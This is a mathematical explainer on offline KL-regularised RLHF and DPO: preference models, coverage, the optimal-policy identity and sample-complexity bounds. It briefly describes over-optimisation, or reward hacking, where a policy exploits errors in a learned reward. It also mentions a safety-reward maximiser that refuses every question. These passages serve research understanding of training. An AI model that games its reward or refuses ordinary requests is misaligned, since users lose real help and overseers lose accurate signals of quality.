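# Theoretical guarantees for offline KL-regularised RLHF and the assumptions they require

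## What is being learned, and what does a guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In the offline version, people compare pairs of responses before training starts, and training uses only that fixed set of comparisons. The method is KL-regularised if it also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and collected rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts for that model, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

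Theoretical guarantees bound how far the trained model can fall short of some better model, given a certain number of comparisons and a list of assumptions. Much of the difficulty in reading these theorems is identifying the better model and the units of the shortfall.

### The set-up

A policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over whole responses. Each of the n examples in the dataset starts with a prompt x drawn from a distribution ρ. The reference policy π_ref, which is the language model before preference training, independently generates two responses to x, and a person picks the better one.

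*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up, as do many other theorems. In practice, the reference policy does not always generate the data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models with supervised training only, but some came from models that had already been through RLHF. People also reuse public datasets without having the model that generated them, in which case the assumption that the reference policy generated the data holds only approximately.

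A language model writes one token at a time, but theorists usually treat the whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response), and the episode ends. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) justifies this treatment on the grounds that the state partway through a response is the text so far and each new token changes it deterministically, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling.

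The penalty is also the same in both views. In the token-level version that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, the reward arrives at the last token, and every token carries a penalty of β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under π and π_ref. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token penalties add up to β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the penalty on the whole response y.

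This simplification makes the number of actions very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and any dataset contains only a negligible fraction of them. The simplification also fails when something random happens between the model's actions. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) treats that case separately, with different bounds.

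### Preferences, rewards and the penalty

To get from comparisons to a notion of quality, nearly all of this theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and a person prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. Rewards therefore have a definite scale, and assuming a bound on them limits how strongly people can prefer one response to another. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on reward differences. The model also excludes cycles, in which people tend to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

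The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with x drawn from ρ and y from π.

It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite when π can produce a response that π_ref never produces. Training aims to maximise

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the penalty weight β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. Many papers write η for 1/β. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use η for β itself, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing two bounds.

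Two-stage RLHF learns the reward and the policy separately. The first stage fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class of reward functions the one that maximises the sum of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. The second stage replaces the true reward in J_β with r̂ and searches for the best policy, usually with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Song and colleagues call the method "online" because this search samples new responses from the policy being trained. But no person judges those responses, so the method is still offline with respect to human data.

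*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a one-stage method, DPO. The best policy for J_β has a closed form, so a policy can stand in for a reward. DPO scores each response by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), substitutes these scores for the reward model's in the likelihood above, and adjusts π directly. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

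### Over-optimisation and coverage

Both methods learn about reward only from the responses in the data. For other responses, the learned reward is an extrapolation, and some of its values will be too high. Optimisation shifts probability towards these overrated responses, so the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Xiong and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of curves adapted from earlier experiments by Gao and others. The learned and true rewards rise together while the policy still resembles the one that produced the data, then diverge.

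Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting. The problem is that the dataset has no record of how people would have judged responses they were never shown. Rafailov and colleagues say one reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is strong enough to do this.

Theorists quantify the danger with a coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient. Huang and colleagues define it as an average:

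C^π = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

Suppose a policy π always gives response A to a prompt. Its coverage coefficient C^π is then 1/π_ref(A), which is 2 if π_ref gives A with probability 1/2 and 1000 if π_ref gives A with probability 1/1000. In the first case, half of all sampled responses are A. In the second, 500 comparisons contain 1,000 sampled responses, and the chance that none of them is A is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Between the two cases, the KL divergence of π from π_ref rises tenfold, from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to log 1000 ≈ 6.9, while the coverage coefficient rises five-hundredfold.

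Other papers use the worst case, the largest value of π/π_ref over all prompts and responses. The average and the maximum are equal for a policy with only one response, but they can differ widely in general. If π_ref gives A with probability 1/1000 and π gives it with probability 1/100, the largest ratio is 10, while the average is only about 1.08 because π seldom produces A. A theorem stated in terms of the average therefore requires a weaker assumption.

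Single-policy coverage means that the coefficient is moderate for the policy the learner wants to match. All-policy coverage is a much stronger condition because the coefficient must be moderate for every policy in the class. If the class contained every possible policy over those 100-token responses, it would include one that always gives the rarest response, and that policy's coefficient would be at least 10^470.

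These ratios don't reflect similarity between responses. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a coefficient, D², that does. It is the smallest number such that, for any two reward functions in the class, the squared difference at any response is at most D² times their average squared difference on the data. If no structure links the responses to a single prompt, a response with probability p requires a D² of 1/p, as before. If rewards are linear in d features, a well-chosen reference policy reduces D² to the order of d, however many responses there are.

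### Reading a sample-complexity theorem

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues, for a modified version of DPO, is a typical specimen. Write J(π) for the expected true reward E[r(x, y)], with no penalty, and π̂ for the policy that training returns. For any comparison policy π*, and a β chosen to suit it, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(C^(π*)·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

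R_max is the largest possible reward, V_max bounds the reward differences that policies in the class can encode, and ≲ omits a constant factor. Setting the right-hand side equal to a target error ε and solving for n gives a sufficient number of comparisons, proportional to C^(π*)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε². Halving the error quadruples this number, and moving from a comparison policy with coverage 2 to one with coverage 1000 multiplies it by 500.

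The guarantee allows a failure probability δ because the dataset is random and any method can fail on an unlucky draw. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the logarithm. The size of the policy class, |Π|, appears in the same logarithm for a related reason. Suppose that, with n comparisons, the chance that the learner's estimate for one particular policy is off by more than ε is at most e^(−cnε²), for some constant c. The chance that the estimate for any of the |Π| policies is off by that much is then at most |Π|·e^(−cnε²). Setting this equal to δ gives n = log(|Π|/δ)/(cε²), which has the same form as the theorem.

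For an infinite class, a covering number replaces |Π|. This is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen distance ε of one of them. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that linear functions with d parameters and radius R have a covering number of order (1 + R/ε)^d, whose logarithm grows in proportion to d. This kind of counting gives impractically large figures for a language model. A model with 1.3 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 × 1.3 billion) settings, so log|Π| can reach about 14 billion, while the InstructGPT reward data has 33,000 prompts. The theorems are useful for showing how the error scales with coverage, reward range and n, but hardly at all for working out how much data to collect.

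The returned policy in such a theorem is usually the exact maximiser of the training objective, so the guarantee does not cover an optimiser's failure to find it. In some papers, including both of those led by Zhao, the basic theorem is for noisy numerical ratings, so n is the number of ratings, and an extension covers comparisons.

### Two kinds of gap

The theorem above bounds the plain gap, which is the expected reward lost against a comparison policy, without counting the penalty. Many other papers bound the regularised gap, max J_β − J_β(π̂), which is the shortfall from the best value of the objective including the penalty. Huang and colleagues use π* for any policy one might want to match, while in the regularised papers it is usually the maximiser of J_β.

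The two can differ greatly. For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, π_ref gives A with probability 1/1000, and β = 1. The policy that maximises J_β reweights each response by e^(r/β), which raises the probability of A only to 0.0027. The plain gap in the table is measured against the policy that always gives A.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | J_β | Plain gap | Regularised gap |
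|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref, unchanged | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.0007 |
| Best policy for J_β | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Always A | 1 | 6.908 | −5.908 | 0 | 5.909 |

A policy that has learned nothing scores within 0.0007 of the optimum on the regularised objective, yet it misses 99.9% of the available reward. The policy that always gives the better response scores far lower on that objective than either the optimal policy or the one that has learned nothing.

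Which gap matters depends on the purpose of the penalty. Xiong and colleagues treat the penalty as part of the goal, which makes the regularised gap the right measure. They argue that a policy that only maximises reward loses diversity and fidelity, and give the example of a "safety reward" whose maximiser tends to refuse every question. If the penalty is only a way to cope with errors in the learned reward, the gap in true reward matters instead, and a small regularised gap may be of very little use.

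One inequality connects them. Writing out both definitions and dropping a term that cannot be positive gives, for any comparison policy π*,

plain gap ≤ regularised gap + β·KL(π*‖π_ref).

A small regularised gap therefore implies a small gap in expected reward when β times the divergence from π_ref of the policy one wants to match is small. In the example, β = 0.05, the default in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, is small enough. The best policy for J_β now gives A more than 99.99% of the time, and the unchanged π_ref has a regularised gap of 0.65. But a single 100-token response whose tokens each have reference probability 1/2 has log(1/π_ref) ≈ 69. At the same β, always giving that response incurs a penalty of about 3.5, more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1.

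Much of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from whether they measure the regularised or the unregularised reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point out that most earlier work on KL regularisation measured the unregularised reward, which requires at least the order of 1/ε² samples, while recent papers switched to the regularised objective, for which 1/ε can be enough. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) also scores policies by the regularised gap. At ε = 0.01 the two rates are 10,000 and 100, before any constants, but the faster rate is of order 1/(βε), with β fixed. For it to guarantee an unregularised gap of about ε, the inequality requires β·KL(π*‖π_ref) to be no larger than about ε. For a fixed comparison policy, β must then shrink in proportion to ε, which makes 1/(βε) of order 1/ε².

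## How does a policy stand for a reward?

The penalised objective J_β has exactly one maximiser, given by a short formula. Inverting the formula shows how much better one response is than another, given the maximiser and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this inversion.

### The policy that maximises the objective

An unrestricted policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The objective is then a sum over all responses y:

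J_β(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Writing r(y) as β log e^(r(y)/β) and moving it inside the logarithm gives

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator would be a policy if it added up to one over all responses. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) be its actual total, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The denominator is now Z·π*(y). Since the probabilities π(y) add up to one, Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

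J_β(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. So π* is the only maximiser, and its score is β log Z.

The same line gives an exact expression for the regularised gap. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states in a lemma that the gap of any policy π is β·KL(π‖π*), averaged over prompts. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 1, π* gives A with probability 0.00271, so the policy that always gives A has a gap of log(1/0.00271) ≈ 5.91, as in the table there.

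For the formula to hold, the policy class must be unrestricted, or at least contain π*, and Z must be finite. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that Z is always finite if there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise, Z can be infinite. Suppose there is one response of each length k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, π_ref gives it with probability 2^(−k), and its reward is k. At β = 1, always giving the response of length k scores k − k log 2 ≈ 0.31k, which grows without limit, so there is no best policy. At β = 2, Z is finite and the formula holds again. In practice, Z is finite because language models have a maximum response length.

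The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman credits Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) with the same or closely related results in control theory. On this account, researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

The penalty weight sets how far π* moves. For two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

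One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Reading the reward back

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives, with the prompt restored,

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward of π*, and the second depends only on the prompt. For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it exactly is infeasible, but the second term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

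Take three responses with π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref·e^r | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. Each log ratio in the last column equals the true reward minus log Z, which is about 1.027. The log ratios therefore differ by 1 between A and B and by 1 between B and C, exactly as the true rewards do.

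A response can lose probability even if its reward is above average. B's reward is 1 and the average reward under π_ref is 0.7, yet B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.292. This happens because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is higher than the average reward whenever rewards vary.

The reward read from a trained policy also depends on the penalty weight β and on π_ref, the model that training started from. If β were 2, the same π* would encode reward differences of 2 and 2. If β were 1 and π_ref gave each response probability 1/3, the differences would be about 0.49 and 0.59.

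### From log ratios to the DPO loss

Substituting the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry probability puts β log Z(x) into both rewards, where it cancels:

P(a beats b | x) = σ( β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) ).

If choices in the preference model depended on the absolute level of the rewards, Z(x) would stay in the formula and the method would lose its main convenience.

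Nobody knows π* in advance, so DPO puts a trainable policy π in its place and chooses the one that makes the recorded judgements most likely. Writing y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, Rafailov and colleagues minimise the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The three-response example shows how this recovers π*. People prefer C to B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, so suppose C wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons. If Δ is the implicit reward of C minus that of B, the log-likelihood is 731·log σ(Δ) + 269·log σ(−Δ), which is largest when σ(Δ) = 0.731, so Δ = 1. If B also beats A in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the implicit reward of B minus that of A is 1 as well. Then π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5)·e ≈ 1.63 and π(C)/π(B) = (0.2/0.3)·e ≈ 1.81. Because the probabilities must add up to one, these ratios give the policy (0.179,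 0.292, 0.529), which is π*, and DPO reaches it without computing Z.

During training, each comparison pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down, with a weight of β times σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start, π equals π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero and the σ factor is 1/2 for every pair. The factor falls to 0.12 for a pair the policy ranks correctly with an implicit reward margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate into repetitive text.

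The cancellation also works for rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking one place at a time, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to e^r. A factor that depends only on the prompt cancels at every place. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train on programs that pass different sets of tests. It ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. Training then maximises the total probability of all full rankings that respect those comparisons. With a single comparison, the loss reduces to DPO's.

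### Which rewards can a policy encode?

If two rewards differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, comparisons cannot distinguish them. They also give the same π*, because the extra factor appears in both π_ref·e^(r/β) and Z and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore group such rewards into the same class.

Their main theorem assumes that β is positive and that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Each class of rewards then contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this member. A further proposition shows that each class has only one such member. If two policies π and π′ encoded rewards that differed by f(x), then π′ would equal π·e^(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = e^(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the policies are the same. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (5,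 6, 7) belong to the same class, and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) is the member that a policy encodes.

Conversely, any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). With this reward, Z = Σ π_ref·(π/π_ref) = Σ π = 1, so the formula for the optimal policy returns π itself. Yamashita and colleagues use this fact to interpret the log ratios of their policy while it is still training. The policy must have full support because the implicit reward of a response with zero probability would be minus infinity.

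So every full-support policy is optimal for some reward, which makes this kind of optimality a very weak property. In the example, the policy (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) is optimal for the rewards (0.47, −0.69, −1.39), which reverse the true order of the responses. The subtitle of Rafailov et al.'s paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is equally true of a badly trained model, whose implicit reward is bad.

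### When DPO and two-stage RLHF agree

Each policy in a class Π encodes a reward, so Π defines a class of rewards. DPO is maximum-likelihood estimation over that reward class, using the same likelihood as the first stage of two-stage RLHF.

DPO and two-stage RLHF return the same policy if the reward model in two-stage RLHF is fitted over the same class of rewards. The first stage selects the reward β log(π̂/π_ref), where π̂ is the policy DPO returns. The second stage finds the optimal policy for this reward, which is π̂ by the converse above. The argument holds for any amount of data because both methods make the same errors.

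In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for β = 1 and exact optimisation. Their reward class consists of plain log-probabilities rather than log ratios, so they also have to assume that the policies maximising the likelihood lie in Π. They then test the prediction on summarisation with Pythia models. For the two-stage method, they sample 25 summaries per prompt, rank them with a reward model, and train on the best and worst of each batch. Both methods use the DPO loss, the same human data and the same hyperparameters, and the policies and reward models start from the same supervised checkpoint. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still rated the two-stage results clearly higher.

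At least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed, since an experiment can't refute a theorem. The reward models had an extra output layer, so the policy and reward classes matched only approximately. Neural networks are also never trained to an exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues instead emphasise that a good reward function may be simpler than the policy that is optimal for it, and that networks may learn simple functions from less data. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected good summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. This makes the gap in complexity plausible for summarisation, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

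The correspondence between classes also links reward realisability, which means that the reward class contains the true reward, to policy realisability, which means that the policy class contains π*. Huang and colleagues note that the two assumptions are equivalent for their modified penalty, and the same is true under KL. If the policy class consists of the policies π_ref·e^(r/β)/Z for every r in the reward class, it contains π* exactly when the reward class contains the true reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

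The reward that a policy encodes depends on β. Suppose a policy class contains only π_ref and the policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). At β = 1, the second policy encodes the true rewards (0, 1, 2), up to a shift. At β = 0.5, it encodes (0, 0.5, 1) instead. The optimal policy for the true rewards is then (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), which the class does not contain. Changing β while keeping the same policy class can therefore make a realisability assumption false.

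Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires π* to give the response people prefer a higher probability than the one they reject. The derivation above does not use this condition, and a small example shows that it isn't needed. Suppose π_ref gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 1. Then π* gives A a probability of about 0.768 and B about 0.232, even though people prefer B 73% of the time. The log ratios of π* to π_ref are −0.159 for A and 0.841 for B. They differ by 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, which matches the preference rate for B. With enough comparisons, both DPO and two-stage RLHF recover this π*.

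Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected response in such cases, so their objection is better read as a criticism of the objective that RLHF and DPO share. When the reference policy is poor and β is large, the KL penalty can outweigh people's preferences, and the DPO loss can fall without the model coming to favour the better response. This is a fair concern when choosing β, but it does not undermine the equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

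### Where exact optima stop helping

The identity relates an exactly known reward to an exactly optimal policy, but neither is available in training. With 100 comparisons of B and C instead of 1,000, the number of wins for C typically varies by about 4 either side of 73. The fitted reward difference is 0.80 if C wins 69 times and 1.21 if C wins 77 times. The identity converts either estimate into a policy but does not show which is closer to the true difference, so a guarantee needs a separate statistical argument to bound the error.

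That argument usually controls the error on average over the responses that π_ref generates. Song and colleagues point out that the common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF often relies on the much stronger assumption that the implicit reward is accurate at every response. They consider this unrealistic for a model trained on a finite dataset.

The difference matters for responses outside the data. If π_ref never gives C, then π*(C) = 0 whatever the reward of C is, and no log ratio can recover that reward. If π_ref gives C so rarely that the dataset has no example of it, the comparisons fix only the ratio π(B)/π(A), at about 1.63. The policy (0.038, 0.062, 0.9) then has the same DPO loss as (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), as does every other policy with that ratio. In the example, the requirement that probabilities sum to one determined the policy only because the comparisons covered all three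 responses.

Most practical policy classes are also restricted, so they may not contain π*. DPO and two-stage RLHF can then return different policies, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs small examples of each outperforming the other. Replacing the KL penalty with another changes the formula for the implicit reward, and for some penalties the inversion fails.

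The identity for whole responses assumes that the policy makes every random choice, as it does in plain text generation. A token-by-token version also holds in that setting. For a partial response s, let F(s) = β log E[e^(r/β)], where the expectation is over π_ref's completions of s. Then β times the log ratio of π* to π_ref for the next token equals F after that token minus F before it. When these differences are summed over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving r − β log Z. As *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, such log ratios represent differences between values, not the values themselves.

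The cancellation fails if a random event outside the policy's control happens partway through. Suppose a model's only possible action is to call a tool that returns a correct answer half the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every policy makes the same call, so the log ratio is 0 whether or not the answer is correct, even though the rewards differ by 1. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives the general result that, with random transitions, the policy's log ratios alone cannot express the exact reward.

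## Why must rewards be bounded?

A comparison records which response a person chose, but not how much better it was. Most proofs therefore bound the error in the learned reward in two steps. They first show that maximum likelihood gives accurate choice probabilities on pairs drawn from π_ref, then convert those probabilities into reward differences. Only the second step requires the rewards to be bounded.

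### Accurate choice probabilities

Through its implicit reward, every policy in a finite class Π predicts how often one response beats another. Suppose one of these predictions is exactly right. The proofs measure the error of the others by the squared Hellinger distance. If the true chance that a beats b is p and a model puts it at q, this distance is

H² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))².

It is never smaller than (p − q)². A standard lemma, which Huang and colleagues use, says that with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

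average H² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where the average is over prompts from ρ and pairs of responses from π_ref.

The proof starts with a wrong model whose average squared distance from the truth is h². If r is the probability that this model gives the recorded choice in one comparison, divided by the true probability, then √r has expected value 1 − h²/2. Because the n comparisons are independent, the product of √r over the whole dataset has expected value (1 − h²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wrong model fits the data at least as well as the true one is also at most e^(−nh²/2). Summing this bound over at most |Π| wrong models and setting the total equal to δ, as before, gives the lemma.

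With 1,000 policies, δ = 5% and 33,000 independent comparisons, the bound is 0.0006, so the root-mean-square error in the choice probabilities is at most about 2.4 percentage points, however large the rewards are.

### Dividing by the slope

The logistic function σ flattens as the reward gap z grows. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 1/4 at z = 0 and close to e^(−z) when z is large. A small error in a probability therefore becomes an error in the reward gap that is 1/slope times as large.

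Suppose the same two responses are compared 1,000 times. If their rewards differ by 5, the worse response wins about 7 times. If they differ by 10, it wins 0.05 times on average, so in about 96% of such datasets it never wins. A gap of 20 would almost always produce the same data. When the worse response never wins, the log-likelihood of a gap Δ is 1,000·log σ(Δ), which keeps rising as Δ grows, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the gap unless the rewards are bounded.

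An error of 0.001 in the choice probability shifts the estimated reward gap by 0.004 when the true gap is 0 and by about 0.15 when it is 5. When the true gap is 10, lowering the probability by 0.001 gives an estimate of 6.9, and raising it by 0.00005 puts it above 1, which no finite gap can produce.

To deal with this, theorems assume that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so no two true rewards differ by more than R_max. The bound then contains a factor for the worst slope.

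| R_max | Strongest possible preference | 1/slope at a gap of R_max | e^(2R_max) | e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,026 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues has e^(2R_max) in the reward shortfall, so the number of comparisons grows with its square, e^(4R_max).

### Policies that encode larger rewards

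R_max bounds the true reward, but a policy in the class may encode much larger rewards. For example, if two responses have rewards 0 and 1, equal probabilities under π_ref, and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time. A policy that gives the worse response one time in a billion encodes a reward difference of 20.7. Implicit rewards can easily become this large for long responses, because log ratios add up over tokens. Doubling the probability of every token in a 100-token response raises its log ratio by 69, and so its implicit reward by 6.9 at β = 0.1.

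Hence the second assumption, bounded implicit rewards. For a KL penalty, it requires

|β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))| ≤ V_max

for every policy π in the class, every prompt x and every pair of responses a and b. Huang and colleagues state it for their modified penalty, which replaces the logarithm with another function of π/π_ref.

Fortunately, V_max does not end up in an exponent. Their conversion lemma takes a true difference z of size at most R and a learned difference z′ of size at most V, with V ≥ R ≥ 1, and gives

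|z − z′| ≤ 4V·e^(2R)·|σ(z) − σ(z′)|.

The bound is linear in V because wins by the worse response are evidence against a model that exaggerates the reward gap. If the true gap is 5, the worse response wins 0.67% of comparisons, but under a model with a gap of 50 it would almost never win. The true and modelled probabilities differ by about 0.0067 whether the model's gap is 50 or 500.

One way to control V_max is to remove every policy with an implicit reward difference above 2R_max from the class. The optimal policy's implicit reward differences equal the true ones, so in theory this sets V_max to 2R_max without losing the optimal policy. But filtering requires checking all pairs of responses for every policy, and R_max is unknown in practice.

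Capping each response's implicit reward separately is easier, but Huang and colleagues warn that it can exclude the optimal policy, because implicit rewards contain an unknown shift that depends on the prompt. In the earlier example with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy's implicit reward for the worst response is −1.027, so restricting implicit rewards to the true range of 0 to 2 would exclude that policy.

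Clipping the loss does not change the policy class. It limits each difference in implicit reward in the likelihood to the range [−2R_max, 2R_max], setting any value outside it to the nearest endpoint. True differences never reach these limits, so the correct choice probabilities remain available. The clipped loss is flat beyond the limits, so a policy cannot increase the likelihood by pushing a difference further past them. However, the gradient also cannot correct a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by more than 2R_max. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that training finds the exact maximiser.

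### The exact estimation bound

With clipping, the formal lemma in the appendix of Huang and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[(clipped learned difference − true difference)²] ≤ 128·R_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n,

for pairs drawn from π_ref. It assumes that the class contains the optimal policy for their penalty. The constant comes from squaring the conversion lemma with R = R_max and V = 2R_max, which gives 64·R_max²·e^(4R_max), and multiplying by the Hellinger bound. (The written proof sets both ranges to 2R_max, which would give e^(8R_max), but its constants match the values used here.) The sketch in the main text gives V_max·e^(2R_max) for the squared error instead. Those powers do not lead to the factor in the final theorem, so the formal lemma is the one to use.

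For 1,000 policies, δ = 5% and R_max = 1, the lemma requires about 6.9 million comparisons to guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.1. At R_max = 5, it requires about 1.5 × 10^15. With R_max = 1 and 33,000 comparisons, the bound on the squared error is 2.1, which is uninformative because rating all responses equally good guarantees a squared error of at most 1.

This lemma does not involve V_max, but the next step does. The trained policy is optimal for its own unclipped implicit reward, so the rest of the proof needs the unclipped error. Clipping changes a learned difference only when its absolute value exceeds 2R_max. The true difference is at most R_max in absolute value, so the clipped estimate is then wrong by at least R_max. If ε² is the average squared error in the lemma, this happens on at most a fraction ε²/R_max² of pairs from π_ref, and removing the clipping adds at most V_max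 to the error on each such pair. Extending the bound to other policies introduces their coverage and multiplies ε by a factor of up to 2V_max/R_max.

Clipping therefore doesn't improve the theorem's dependence on V_max. Without it, the conversion lemma directly gives a squared error of 32·V_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the final guarantee is still linear in V_max. Filtering does remove that dependence, but it is difficult. The authors include clipping mainly for that reason and because they expect it to help in practice. A two-stage method can avoid the problem more easily by limiting its reward model's outputs to the range from 0 to R_max.

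### Is the exponential factor unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues are partly right to call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model", but the size of the exponent depends on the proof.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) gives a tighter conversion. If both reward differences lie between −R and R, the reward error is at most 3 + e^R times the probability error. Squaring this multiplier gives a factor of roughly e^(2R) in the number of comparisons needed, instead of e^(4R). *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains an earlier offline theorem with a factor of e^(2R_max) for linear rewards.

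The conversion lemma of Huang and colleagues is still loose when learned reward differences can reach 2R_max. At R_max = 5, the worst case is a true gap of 5 and a learned gap of 10. The corresponding preference probabilities differ by 0.00665, so the reward error is about 750 times the probability error. The lemma allows a factor of 881,000.

The number of comparisons needed to measure a single gap grows on the order of e^R, not e^(2R), because the observed win rate becomes less noisy as the gap grows. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × slope), so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons at a gap of 5 and 2.2 million at a gap of 10. No analysis based only on choices can remove this growth for a single pair.

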